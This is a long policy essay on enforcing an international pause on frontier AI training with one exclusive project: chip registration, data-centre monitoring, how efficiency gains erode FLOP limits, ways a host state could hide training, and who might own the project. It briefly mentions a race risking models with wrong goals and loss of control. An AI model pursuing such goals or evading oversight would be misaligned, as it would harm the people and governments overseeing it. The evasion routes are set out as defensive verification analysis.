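Large clusters are hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s draw seven megawatts, not counting cooling, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres of about that size. Outsiders can also find many of them. According to *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the research group Epoch AI maps American sites from satellite images, building permits and other local records. For smaller clusters, authorities would need sales records, informers and interviews with technicians, and below about 100 chips the search might become quite difficult. The draft's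 registration deadlines are inconsistent, since its treaty text gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster, while its appendix allows two years for the smallest.

Smuggling makes the count less certain. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for ten clusters of 10,000 chips each.

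New chips are easier to track. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines the factories depend on. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, although China is building its own supply chain. Because AI chips typically last only a few years, the old unregistered stock would matter less over time. Critics have called similar rules in Plan A Orwellian. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that governments have regulated foods such as eggs or milk in much the same way for decades.

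Inspectors would then have to confirm that registered chips stay where they are. In-person visits work but take a lot of labour. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes two checks that need less labour. An inspector can direct a video tour, although a determined cheat could stage it or fake it with AI. Trusted servers can also time a chip's replies, since a long delay suggests that the chip is far away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that physical inspections could begin immediately if states grant access.

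The MAGIC proposal relies more on cloud companies, which already measure their customers' use and could refuse to host large training runs. That would miss developers and governments that own their chips. Policing only the best-known laboratories would not be enough either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

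### Watching the data centres

Most registered chips would keep running existing models for customers (inference), and inspectors would have to distinguish this from training. With the methods of 2025, chips that are training a model exchange far more data than chips running one, so slow cables between the chips would allow inference but make a large training run impractical. Scher and colleagues propose adding tamper-proof cameras, measuring power and heat, and rerunning declared jobs to check that the owner described them truthfully. If these measures together did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

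Data traffic is becoming a less reliable way to tell training from inference. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Making the attempts is inference, so much of the work resembles ordinary use.

Chips could eventually do some of the monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists automatic location tracking and alerts about unauthorised use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since it was published in 2024. Until then, monitoring depends on people on site. Under the draft agreement, visits to military and intelligence data centres would be less intrusive, which makes the agreement easier to sign but leaves the weakest checks where a government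 would most likely hide something.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

A FLOP limit caps the compute used in training, but algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured how fast in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. Capability rises by about 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of training compute rises by one, and better methods added 0.297 units a year at the same compute. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

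If a model needs *C* FLOP today and methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, an equally capable model will need *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. For a model at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and a sixfold yearly gain, the requirement after three years is 10²⁴/6³, or about 4.6 × 10²¹. That is less than half the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s could perform that much computation in three and a half days.

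| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after three years | Years until the run escapes monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (invented, for a slowed rate) | 3.0 × 10²³ | 11.4 |
| Threefold (the rate Scher and colleagues use) | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 |
| Fiftyfold (the top of their range) | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 |

The sixfold figure is rough. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain, mainly because the three families of Llama models they used to measure the value of extra compute produced quite different results. Progress may also be faster for large runs than for small ones, in which case the requirement would fall more slowly as it shrank, and the example overstates the problem.

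A recent disclosure suggests that the problem is already serious. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about four months. If training efficiency rose sixfold a year, a developer could match such a model within a 10²⁴ FLOP limit by the middle of 2029.

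In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute. Another replied that "most" models need not include the strongest, and that the damage depends on how much compute the truly dangerous capabilities require. That is a fair correction, but if progress continues at anything like the recent rate, it only means the problem will arrive later.

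Governments could keep lowering the limit, as the MAGIC proposal suggested. Miotti's treaty would have had them review it every year, and the MIRI draft would let the technical body's director make an immediate 30-day change in an emergency. As the limit fell, inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters and eventually for individual machines. To keep pace with even a threefold yearly gain, the 16-chip rule would have to cover a single H100 within three years.

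Another approach is to limit a result of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. More efficient training methods would not loosen such a limit, because they would lower the loss too. However, pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Inspectors can count chips from outside, but they would need access to a model to measure its loss, so a loss limit would work much better for declared laboratories than for hidden ones.

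### Restricting research

Even without further rules, a pause would slow algorithmic progress somewhat. Researchers test new methods by training models with them, and they could no longer test the most promising ones at full scale. Companies would also have less reason to pay for improvements they could not use. Nobody knows how large the effect would be, and methods that need less compute would become more valuable to anyone trying to stay below the limit.

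Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too. The restrictions in their draft cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and more efficient chips or better ways to make them. A division of the technical body would classify this research as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled research could continue under monitoring. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

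By one estimate, the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Researchers could also be paid to do other work, as when an international centre began funding peaceful projects for former Soviet weapons scientists in 1994 to discourage them from selling their skills. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech.

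Restricting research is the least convincing part of the enforcement system, because a few people with ordinary computers might find a new idea without using enough power to be noticed. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven. AI systems can also do research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up AI development substantially, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models have improved greatly since, and if a pause began now, inspectors would also have to monitor some uses of existing models.

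An exclusive project makes this harder because its own staff would be among the people most likely to discover methods that need less computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues warned that MAGIC might learn to get the same ability from a smaller model, and that anyone who obtained the technique could apply it to the largest models available. A leak from the project would therefore weaken the ban on everyone else.

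### Models and chips that already exist

When the pause begins, companies will already hold models above the limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft lets these stay in use and caps further training at 10²³ FLOP. Miotti's stricter treaty would have banned possessing or using any system above the limit, which would now outlaw many everyday products.

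A ban on possessing openly downloadable models would be close to unenforceable, because the weights are files on countless private computers. Governments can still prevent large modifications, which need a cluster, but they have to assume that the models themselves will remain available forever. If a pause began after someone had released a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people run it, which requires far more intrusive monitoring.

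Governments would also have to decide what to do with models that companies have trained but not released. 机器之心 reported that Kaplan's article charted three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last was much more capable than the company's best public model. Governments could transfer such models to the exclusive project, seal them or order their destruction. Transfer would give the project a strong starting point, but it would also give the project's owners a capability that nobody else had from the first day. Sealing the models, for instance by encrypting the weights and dividing the keys among several governments, would postpone that decision. Destruction is less safe than it sounds, because no inspector can prove that a company kept no copy.

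Whichever they choose, governments need a rule on using old models to train new ones. A small model trained on a large model's answers can gain some of the large model's ability without repeating its training computation. The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques could exclude this method for monitored runs, but not for runs below 10²² FLOP.

Chips are easier to deal with because nobody can copy them. The MIRI draft lets companies keep their chips in monitored buildings. Owners of small clusters would move their chips to larger sites and use them remotely. Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate. If the United States seized chips, the Fifth Amendment would require it to compensate their owners.

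The exclusive project would need only a fraction of this hardware. With 10,000 H100s it could repeat a 10²⁶ training run three times a year, so supplying it is a poor reason to nationalise every data centre. A stronger reason to take chips out of use is to lengthen breakout time, the time a government would need to build a dangerous system after abandoning the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that if states dismantled both the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they still prefer monitoring because the chips are so useful. Switching off surplus chips and sealing them is a cheaper compromise, but a government could break the seals and restart the chips quickly.

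### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme, the best-known case of cheating on a weapons ban, suggests that a large state can hide a forbidden programme for a long time. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which was founded soon afterwards and had dozens of sites and tens of thousands of employees. Officially it was a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines, and it did produce some.

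In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible for years. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect. The decisive evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

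The programme survived for 17 years under the ban before a senior insider exposed it. Kokotajlo's group thinks a state cheating with hidden chips would need ten years or more, and a secret kept as long as this one could outlast that. The case also weakens the hope that a large programme will soon produce a whistleblower. To encourage informers, Scher and colleagues propose asylum for them and their families, and a ban on retaliation.

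An AI agreement would have two advantages over the convention. It would include inspections from the start, and its limit on compute would apply regardless of intent, like the 1946 plan for uranium mines. The convention allows work with dangerous microbes for protective or peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is lawful can depend on what its managers plan to do.

### A legal project as cover for a hidden one

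An exclusive project would partly give up the second advantage. It would lawfully have nearly everything a secret programme needs: chips, experienced researchers, the best methods and a good reason for guards. A government that hosted it could do what the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat and put forbidden work behind permitted work. These are the most obvious routes, with checks drawn largely from the MIRI draft:

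| Way to cheat | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere | Counts by serial number, with every chip treated as working until inspectors witness its destruction |
| Train a secret model on the project's own chips | Comparison of declared jobs with power use and total capacity, and repeat runs of a sample |
| Order extra chips in the project's name | Comparison of factory and sales records with the chips installed |
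| Copy weights or methods to a second site | Control of every data connection and storage device that leaves |
| Lend staff to a hidden laboratory | Interviews, employment records and protected whistleblowers |

The accounts would have to be very accurate. If the project had 100,000 H100s, 1% of its capacity would be enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 12 days, and 10% would be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about four months. The project would therefore have to explain even a gap of a few percent, which a commercial data centre might dismiss as idle time. Rerunning jobs helps, but the same job can give slightly different numbers on different chips, and a cheat could hide small changes within the tolerance allowed for this.

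The project would be easier to check if it were smaller, had no spare chips, and did not share its site with military computing. Inspectors would also need the right to visit other places, because a perfect record at the project's site would not rule out a second laboratory elsewhere. How much of the project's secret work inspectors may see is a separate decision.

### Responding to violations and outsiders

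Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council could then order a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and during that time other members could watch it and search anyone leaving. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

The council can order an inspection only by consensus, which is a serious weakness because its first members, the United States and China, could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for this reason. The draft partly compensates by giving both governments all the technical body's information and leaving their intelligence agencies free to investigate. A treaty with an exclusive project should at least remove the veto for sites connected with the project.

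If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, confiscate hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members taking such action would have to publish their aims and the conditions under which they would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

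States that refuse to join would face the same threats. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before someone else did. Their draft therefore bars members from selling chips or chip-making machines to outsiders without special permission, but lets them keep and use chips under supervision. Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. It already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a similar arrangement could work for AI.

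These penalties would work best against countries that depend on imported chips and cannot strike back. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. If one of them cheated, the other's most credible threat would be to resume its own development, so the agreement depends on each detecting the other's cheating early enough to catch up.

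## Choosing which governments own and run the project

The United States and China are the two countries best able to break a pause, and neither is likely to respect one for long if the other owns the only project allowed to continue. The choice of owner therefore affects whether the pause holds as well as who controls the project. The table compares four possible owners. Its entries are judgements, since no government has tried any of these arrangements for AI.

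| Owner | Who would probably obey the monopoly | Speed of decisions | How rivals would probably react |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Its own companies and the allies it can pressure | Fast | Speed up, spy or threaten sabotage |
| Coalition of democracies | Members, and countries that need their chips and trade | Fairly fast if one member holds most votes | China buys a minor share or builds its own |
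| Body including the US and China | Both leading AI powers and most countries that depend on them | Slow if each has a veto | Few capable rivals remain, but excluded states resent the pair |
| United Nations body | In principle, every member state | Slowest | Least reason to object, but doubters may hedge with secret work |

### A project owned by one state

Most published criticism of national ownership concerns an American project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher are MIRI researchers, and their paper appeared in May 2025, six months before MIRI's draft agreement. They favour Off Switch and Halt, in which governments build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and eventually use them. In the US National Project, the US government takes control of American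 development and races for a decisive military advantage. Under Light-Touch, companies compete with little regulation, much as they do now. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries slow one another down by threatening to disrupt rival projects.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
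| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. They rate the national project well on misuse because it would keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other outsiders. Their main objection is that the project has to hurry. If it raced to automate its own research, it would have little time to notice that its models had the wrong goals, and solving that problem might take decades. Other governments would see a bid for dominance, and Russia might threaten nuclear war or China might sabotage the data centres. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners might fail to overcome another country's nuclear deterrent, in which case the United States would have taken these risks without gaining the advantage it wanted. The researchers also list an authoritarian power grab among the possible failures.

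Much of this criticism is about racing. A national project inside a working pause would have nobody to race, but rivals would first have to accept the pause. Barnett and Scher are more open to an exception for an international project. They write that humanity might embark on a slow project like CERN during a long moratorium, and they list as an open research question which conditions would make such an exception safe.

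It is also unclear whether a national project would put the United States further ahead. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Pooling the chips of all Western developers could speed up American work and widen the lead over China. The project could then stop for safety work at a dangerous moment and still finish first. But China might respond by merging its own developers, possibly faster and more efficiently.

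In a hypothetical case, the United States is 36 months from AGI and China is 48 months away, so the American lead is 12 months. If merging its laboratories saves the United States six months, the lead grows to 18 months. If China then merges its own laboratories and saves eight months, the lead shrinks to ten months. The United States would reach AGI sooner than without the mergers, but with less time to spare for safety. Whether merging lengthens or shortens the lead depends on which country gains more from it.

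Hadshar and Davidson describe other effects that could cancel the gain. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might blockade Taiwan to cut off the project's chip supply, or try harder to steal its models. If Congress had paid for the project to beat China, the project's leaders would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial time, however large their lead. Hadshar and Davidson think merging is probably harmful on balance, mostly because it concentrates power, but they stress their uncertainty.

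A verified pause would change this calculation, since China would have stopped too. It would also give China a new grievance, because the gap would widen each year the American project continued. Chinese leaders could come to see hidden research or sabotage as self-defence.

### A coalition of democracies

The most detailed plan for shared ownership is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It borrows from Intelsat, which the United States and a small group of other countries founded in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's members were shareholders who expected a return, and their votes depended largely on how much they invested and how much they used the network. The United States had about 61% of the votes at first, but members renegotiated the terms, and the definitive agreements that took effect in 1973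 capped any one country's vote at 40%.

"Intelsat for AGI" proposes nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the chip industry depends on them. Other countries could become ordinary members by buying equity and accepting the rules. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, and leaves China out because the United States would probably refuse to include it.

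The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from aggression against members. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

The project would hire one or more private firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the technical work, and would own the models they produced. Members could later vote to let a company sell the technology. Hiring firms would spare governments from building a laboratory from nothing, but would leave them dependent on contractors that understood the models better than the governments did.

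Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among these countries, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two thirds of the founding governments. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing everything once AGI exists.

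Forethought argues that the United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could also pressure it by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment or start a rival programme. These threats sound far-fetched today, but they might become believable if governments thought AGI was close. They might work even if they weren't very believable, because the plan requires so little of the United States.

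The plan would need changes to fit a pause, which it was not written for. It would fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to build a lead that would let the project proceed more cautiously later. The project would not need this lead if everyone else had stopped. The draft treaty also requires permission only for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft. According to Kaplan's December 2026 article for Anthropic, most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Members could therefore lawfully build systems near the frontier without permission. The organisation could lower the threshold and would have to do so under a pause.

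### Who could pass or block a decision

Under the draft treaty, ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes and major ones need two thirds. Major decisions include choosing the contractor, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. If the United States wanted to release a model's weights and the eight other founders all objected, the outcome would depend on who owns the remaining equity, because shares held by companies carry no votes. The table is based on the assumption that the two-thirds rule counts only voting shares.

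| Who holds voting shares | Total voting points | US share of the vote | What the US still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |
| Founders and holders of the reserved 10%, with companies owning the other 23% | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Founders and governments that buy the full 23%, with no votes for the reserve | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Founders, buyers and holders of the reserve, all of them countries | 100 | 52% | 14.7 points |

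In the first two cases the United States could release the weights over the objections of every other founder, but in the other two it would need support from governments outside the founding group. The first case could last for some time, because the project would sell its remaining shares gradually. The reserve might not help much, because the board would seat only countries with more than 1% of the investment, so most holders of reserved shares would probably have no vote on it.

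Forethought's main proposal would also require two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. Its draft treaty leaves this rule out. Under the rule, the United States would need five partners, and any four founders could stop the release. Anyone adapting the draft should restore the rule, because without it the limits on American power could depend on how many shares companies buy.

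Intelsat's interim rules offer another solution. Important decisions needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. Under a rule like this, the largest shareholder needs partners however large its share.

In both versions, the United States would hold more than half the votes, so it could block any proposal and pass ordinary ones alone. The list of major decisions does not include starting or stopping a training run, although the safety policy for development would need two thirds of the votes. If the allies wanted to stop a run that the United States favoured, they might have only the kill switches, and the charter would have to settle whether one government could use them on its own.

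The draft treaty also copies Intelsat's plan to start with temporary terms and renegotiate them later. Permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's smaller members had some leverage in their renegotiation because they could build their own satellites. The smaller members of an AGI project would have much less leverage if talks began after the project had succeeded, so they should settle the permanent voting rules at the start.

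### A body that includes both the United States and China

A coalition of democracies could bind its members, but China could still refuse to join. Forethought concedes that leaving China out could lead to a race or a war. Of the four forms, joint ownership by the United States and China has the clearest advantage for a worldwide pause, because they are the two governments most able to break the ban, and either would lose its share of the project if it did.

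Voting shares would also need careful design. If major decisions required two thirds of the votes and the United States and China each held 35%, either could block any major decision, and together they could pass one without any other country's support. At 30% each, neither could block a decision alone, and together they would need at least one other country's support to pass one. The US and Chinese governments would accept 35% more readily, but 30% would make deadlock less likely and give other countries a better reason to join.

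Giving each of the two governments a veto would make the project slow. Delay matters less under a pause than in a race, but some decisions cannot wait, such as shutting down a model that has begun to behave dangerously. A charter could let either government stop work on its own and require both to agree before work restarts.

The more serious problem is trust, because American and Chinese staff would learn the same methods, and if the agreement collapsed, both countries could start racing from a more advanced position. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that any project with staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, could prevent the theft of models or research. In mid-2025 he also thought Washington and Beijing were very unlikely to close their own programmes in favour of a joint one.

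By December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed on very little beyond the AI dialogue and incident channel announced in September. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that month that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement. The two sides have not announced any limits on what either may train or any commitment to build anything together.

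### A United Nations body

A United Nations project would have the strongest claim to act for everyone, and rivals could not easily call it a tool of American or Chinese power. It would also face the obstacle that stopped Baruch, the Security Council veto. Negotiators could place the project under its own board, as they did with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 35 governors can decide by vote. But when that board finds a country in breach of nuclear safeguards, it reports the case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. All five have nuclear weapons, and two of them, the United States and China, lead the world in AI.

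Bostrom adds that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project and that many such organisations are slow. The United Nations' 2024 report on governing AI proposed a scientific panel, training for poorer countries and better coordination, all much smaller roles than owning a laboratory. The United Nations could more plausibly approve the treaty and host the inspectorate while a smaller group of governments ran the project.

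### What CERN and ITER have delivered

CERN shows that governments can build a large scientific project together. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. They pay mostly in cash, roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. In 2001 managers reported that CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, would cost several hundred million Swiss francs more than planned. It started in September 2008, about three years after the original target, and broke down nine days later, which delayed it by another year. In 2012 its scientists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, the particle they had built it to find.

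ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has gone much worse. The United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea signed its founding agreement in 2006. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first experiments to begin in 2016. In 2024 ITER's managers moved the start of research to 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel to 2039. They also added about €5 billion to a cost that had already passed €20 billion.

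One cause of the trouble was that members supplied much of their share as components, partly so that their own industries would learn the technology. Factories on different continents made parts that had to fit together, and some parts had defects that took a long time to repair. An AGI project would face similar demands, since every owner would want to host a data centre and get work for its own companies. CERN's model of cash payments and one main site would be cheaper and would give inspectors fewer places to watch.

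ITER is an encouraging precedent because the United States, China and Russia have remained partners in it through years of worsening relations, including the war in Ukraine. But fusion research gives no member a sudden military advantage, and both ITER and CERN publish their results. Members also run their own fusion experiments and accelerators, so neither case shows whether governments would give up national projects for a shared one.

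### How the United States could take control

Any project with American participation would need the models, chips and staff of private companies. Bringing these under government control is usually called nationalisation, although The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government can give a company orders, buy some of its shares or take it over, and each route has a different legal basis.

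Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president two powers over industry, which Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The first, which is well established, lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others. The second lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence and make companies accept contracts. The government used the second power to ration metals during the Korean War but has barely used it since, so nobody knows how broadly courts would let it apply.

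On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the strength of the government's legal case depends on what it demands. If it wanted the existing model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms, though Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. Forcing the company to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because the Act does not clearly allow the government to order something a company does not make, and the order might also violate freedom of speech. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that either demand would be unprecedented.

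The Act might secure chips, data centres and technical services for an exclusive project, but it would not make the government the owner. The original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The remaining powers are also insecure. Most were due to lapse on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its draft stopgap spending bill, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap became law in September and funds the government until December 11. The extension probably ends that day too. A longer renewal might narrow the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would limit the Title I priority powers to declared national emergencies,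 natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April.

Buying shares is a gentler route. In August 2025 the US government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, which Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, calls a marked shift from decades of grants and tax incentives. According to the American Action Forum, a federal stake in OpenAI would need new laws because Congress would have to create a fund and choose an agency to hold the shares. Even large stakes in several laboratories would not produce an exclusive project, because the laboratories would still compete with each other.

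A full takeover would almost certainly need an act of Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without one, even during a war. The best precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that made it. But the government had paid for those plants itself, whereas it would have to compensate the investors who own today's AI companies.

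### The 2026 dispute over nationalisation

Nationalisation had become a mainstream subject by the summer of 2026. In March, Sam Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the major AI companies, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quoted President Trump saying that his and Sanders's economic views "aren't that far apart". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax", according to Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said he had been warning other technology executives for six months that the government would nationalise their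 companies, according to Fortune (2026).

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to go much further than buying shares. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. After readers took this as a call for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wanted the companies expropriated, and suggested giving their owners $20 and bus fare. No court would accept that as fair compensation. He also objects that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, a problem that public ownership could make worse if the Pentagon ended up in charge. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the government should nationalize the two companies if investors lose confidence in them,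 and then direct their models towards democratic values instead of profit.

Adam Thierer opposes any government ownership, including minority stakes. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that societies discover which technologies work through competition, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would choose which firms and designs survive. He adds that government control of information technology threatens free speech. He would rely instead on broad taxes and general regulation.

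Both sides are mostly arguing about who should own an industry that keeps growing. Under a pause, Thierer's warning about lost innovation matters less for AI above the limit, because governments would be slowing its development on purpose. His point about political choice still applies, because the owners of the only project would decide which designs anyone tried. Ackerman's case has a different gap, which is that confiscating the American companies would not stop Chinese ones. Without an agreement, it could produce the national race that worries Barnett and Scher.

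### Regulated companies instead of a public owner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more private companies and let people, pension funds and governments everywhere buy shares in them, a model he calls "open global investment". The host government would set safety rules and could block a product or stop development, but it would promise not to seize the companies or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom expects foreign investors, including powerful people in rival countries, to have less reason to race against or sabotage a company they partly own.

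He also argues that this would be fairer than a national project. An American project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who aren't American. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts global share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92 and a project owned equally by all Americans at 0.96. The comparison favors the companies because it assumes that people would own AGI shares as widely as they own shares in general.

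Ownership can also differ greatly from control. In Bostrom's illustration, a company issues shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes each. If only 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. He prefers both profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders and the host government would have strong reasons to keep the shares with the most votes for themselves.

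The model could work with a monopoly if the United States licensed a single company, banned its competitors and pressed other countries to do the same. The result would be an exclusive project under private ownership. This would avoid the cost of buying the industry and rely on familiar company law. However, a company with shareholders needs revenue, and a cautious project might have nothing to sell for many years. Bostrom also concedes that China might be more willing to close its own laboratories for a joint intergovernmental project than for an American company, even one in which it could buy shares.

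Congress is considering ordinary regulation that would leave several companies competing. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an early December 2026 article in the publication Transformer, compared three major proposals, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That is the closest any of the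 three comes to a pause, though most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

These bills would cost far less than a takeover and would not leave a single owner in control of the technology. They would also give the government the inspectors and legal powers it would need for an exclusive project anyway. But an American regulator cannot license a laboratory in China, so even the strictest of the three bills would slow only the United States unless China adopted matching rules.

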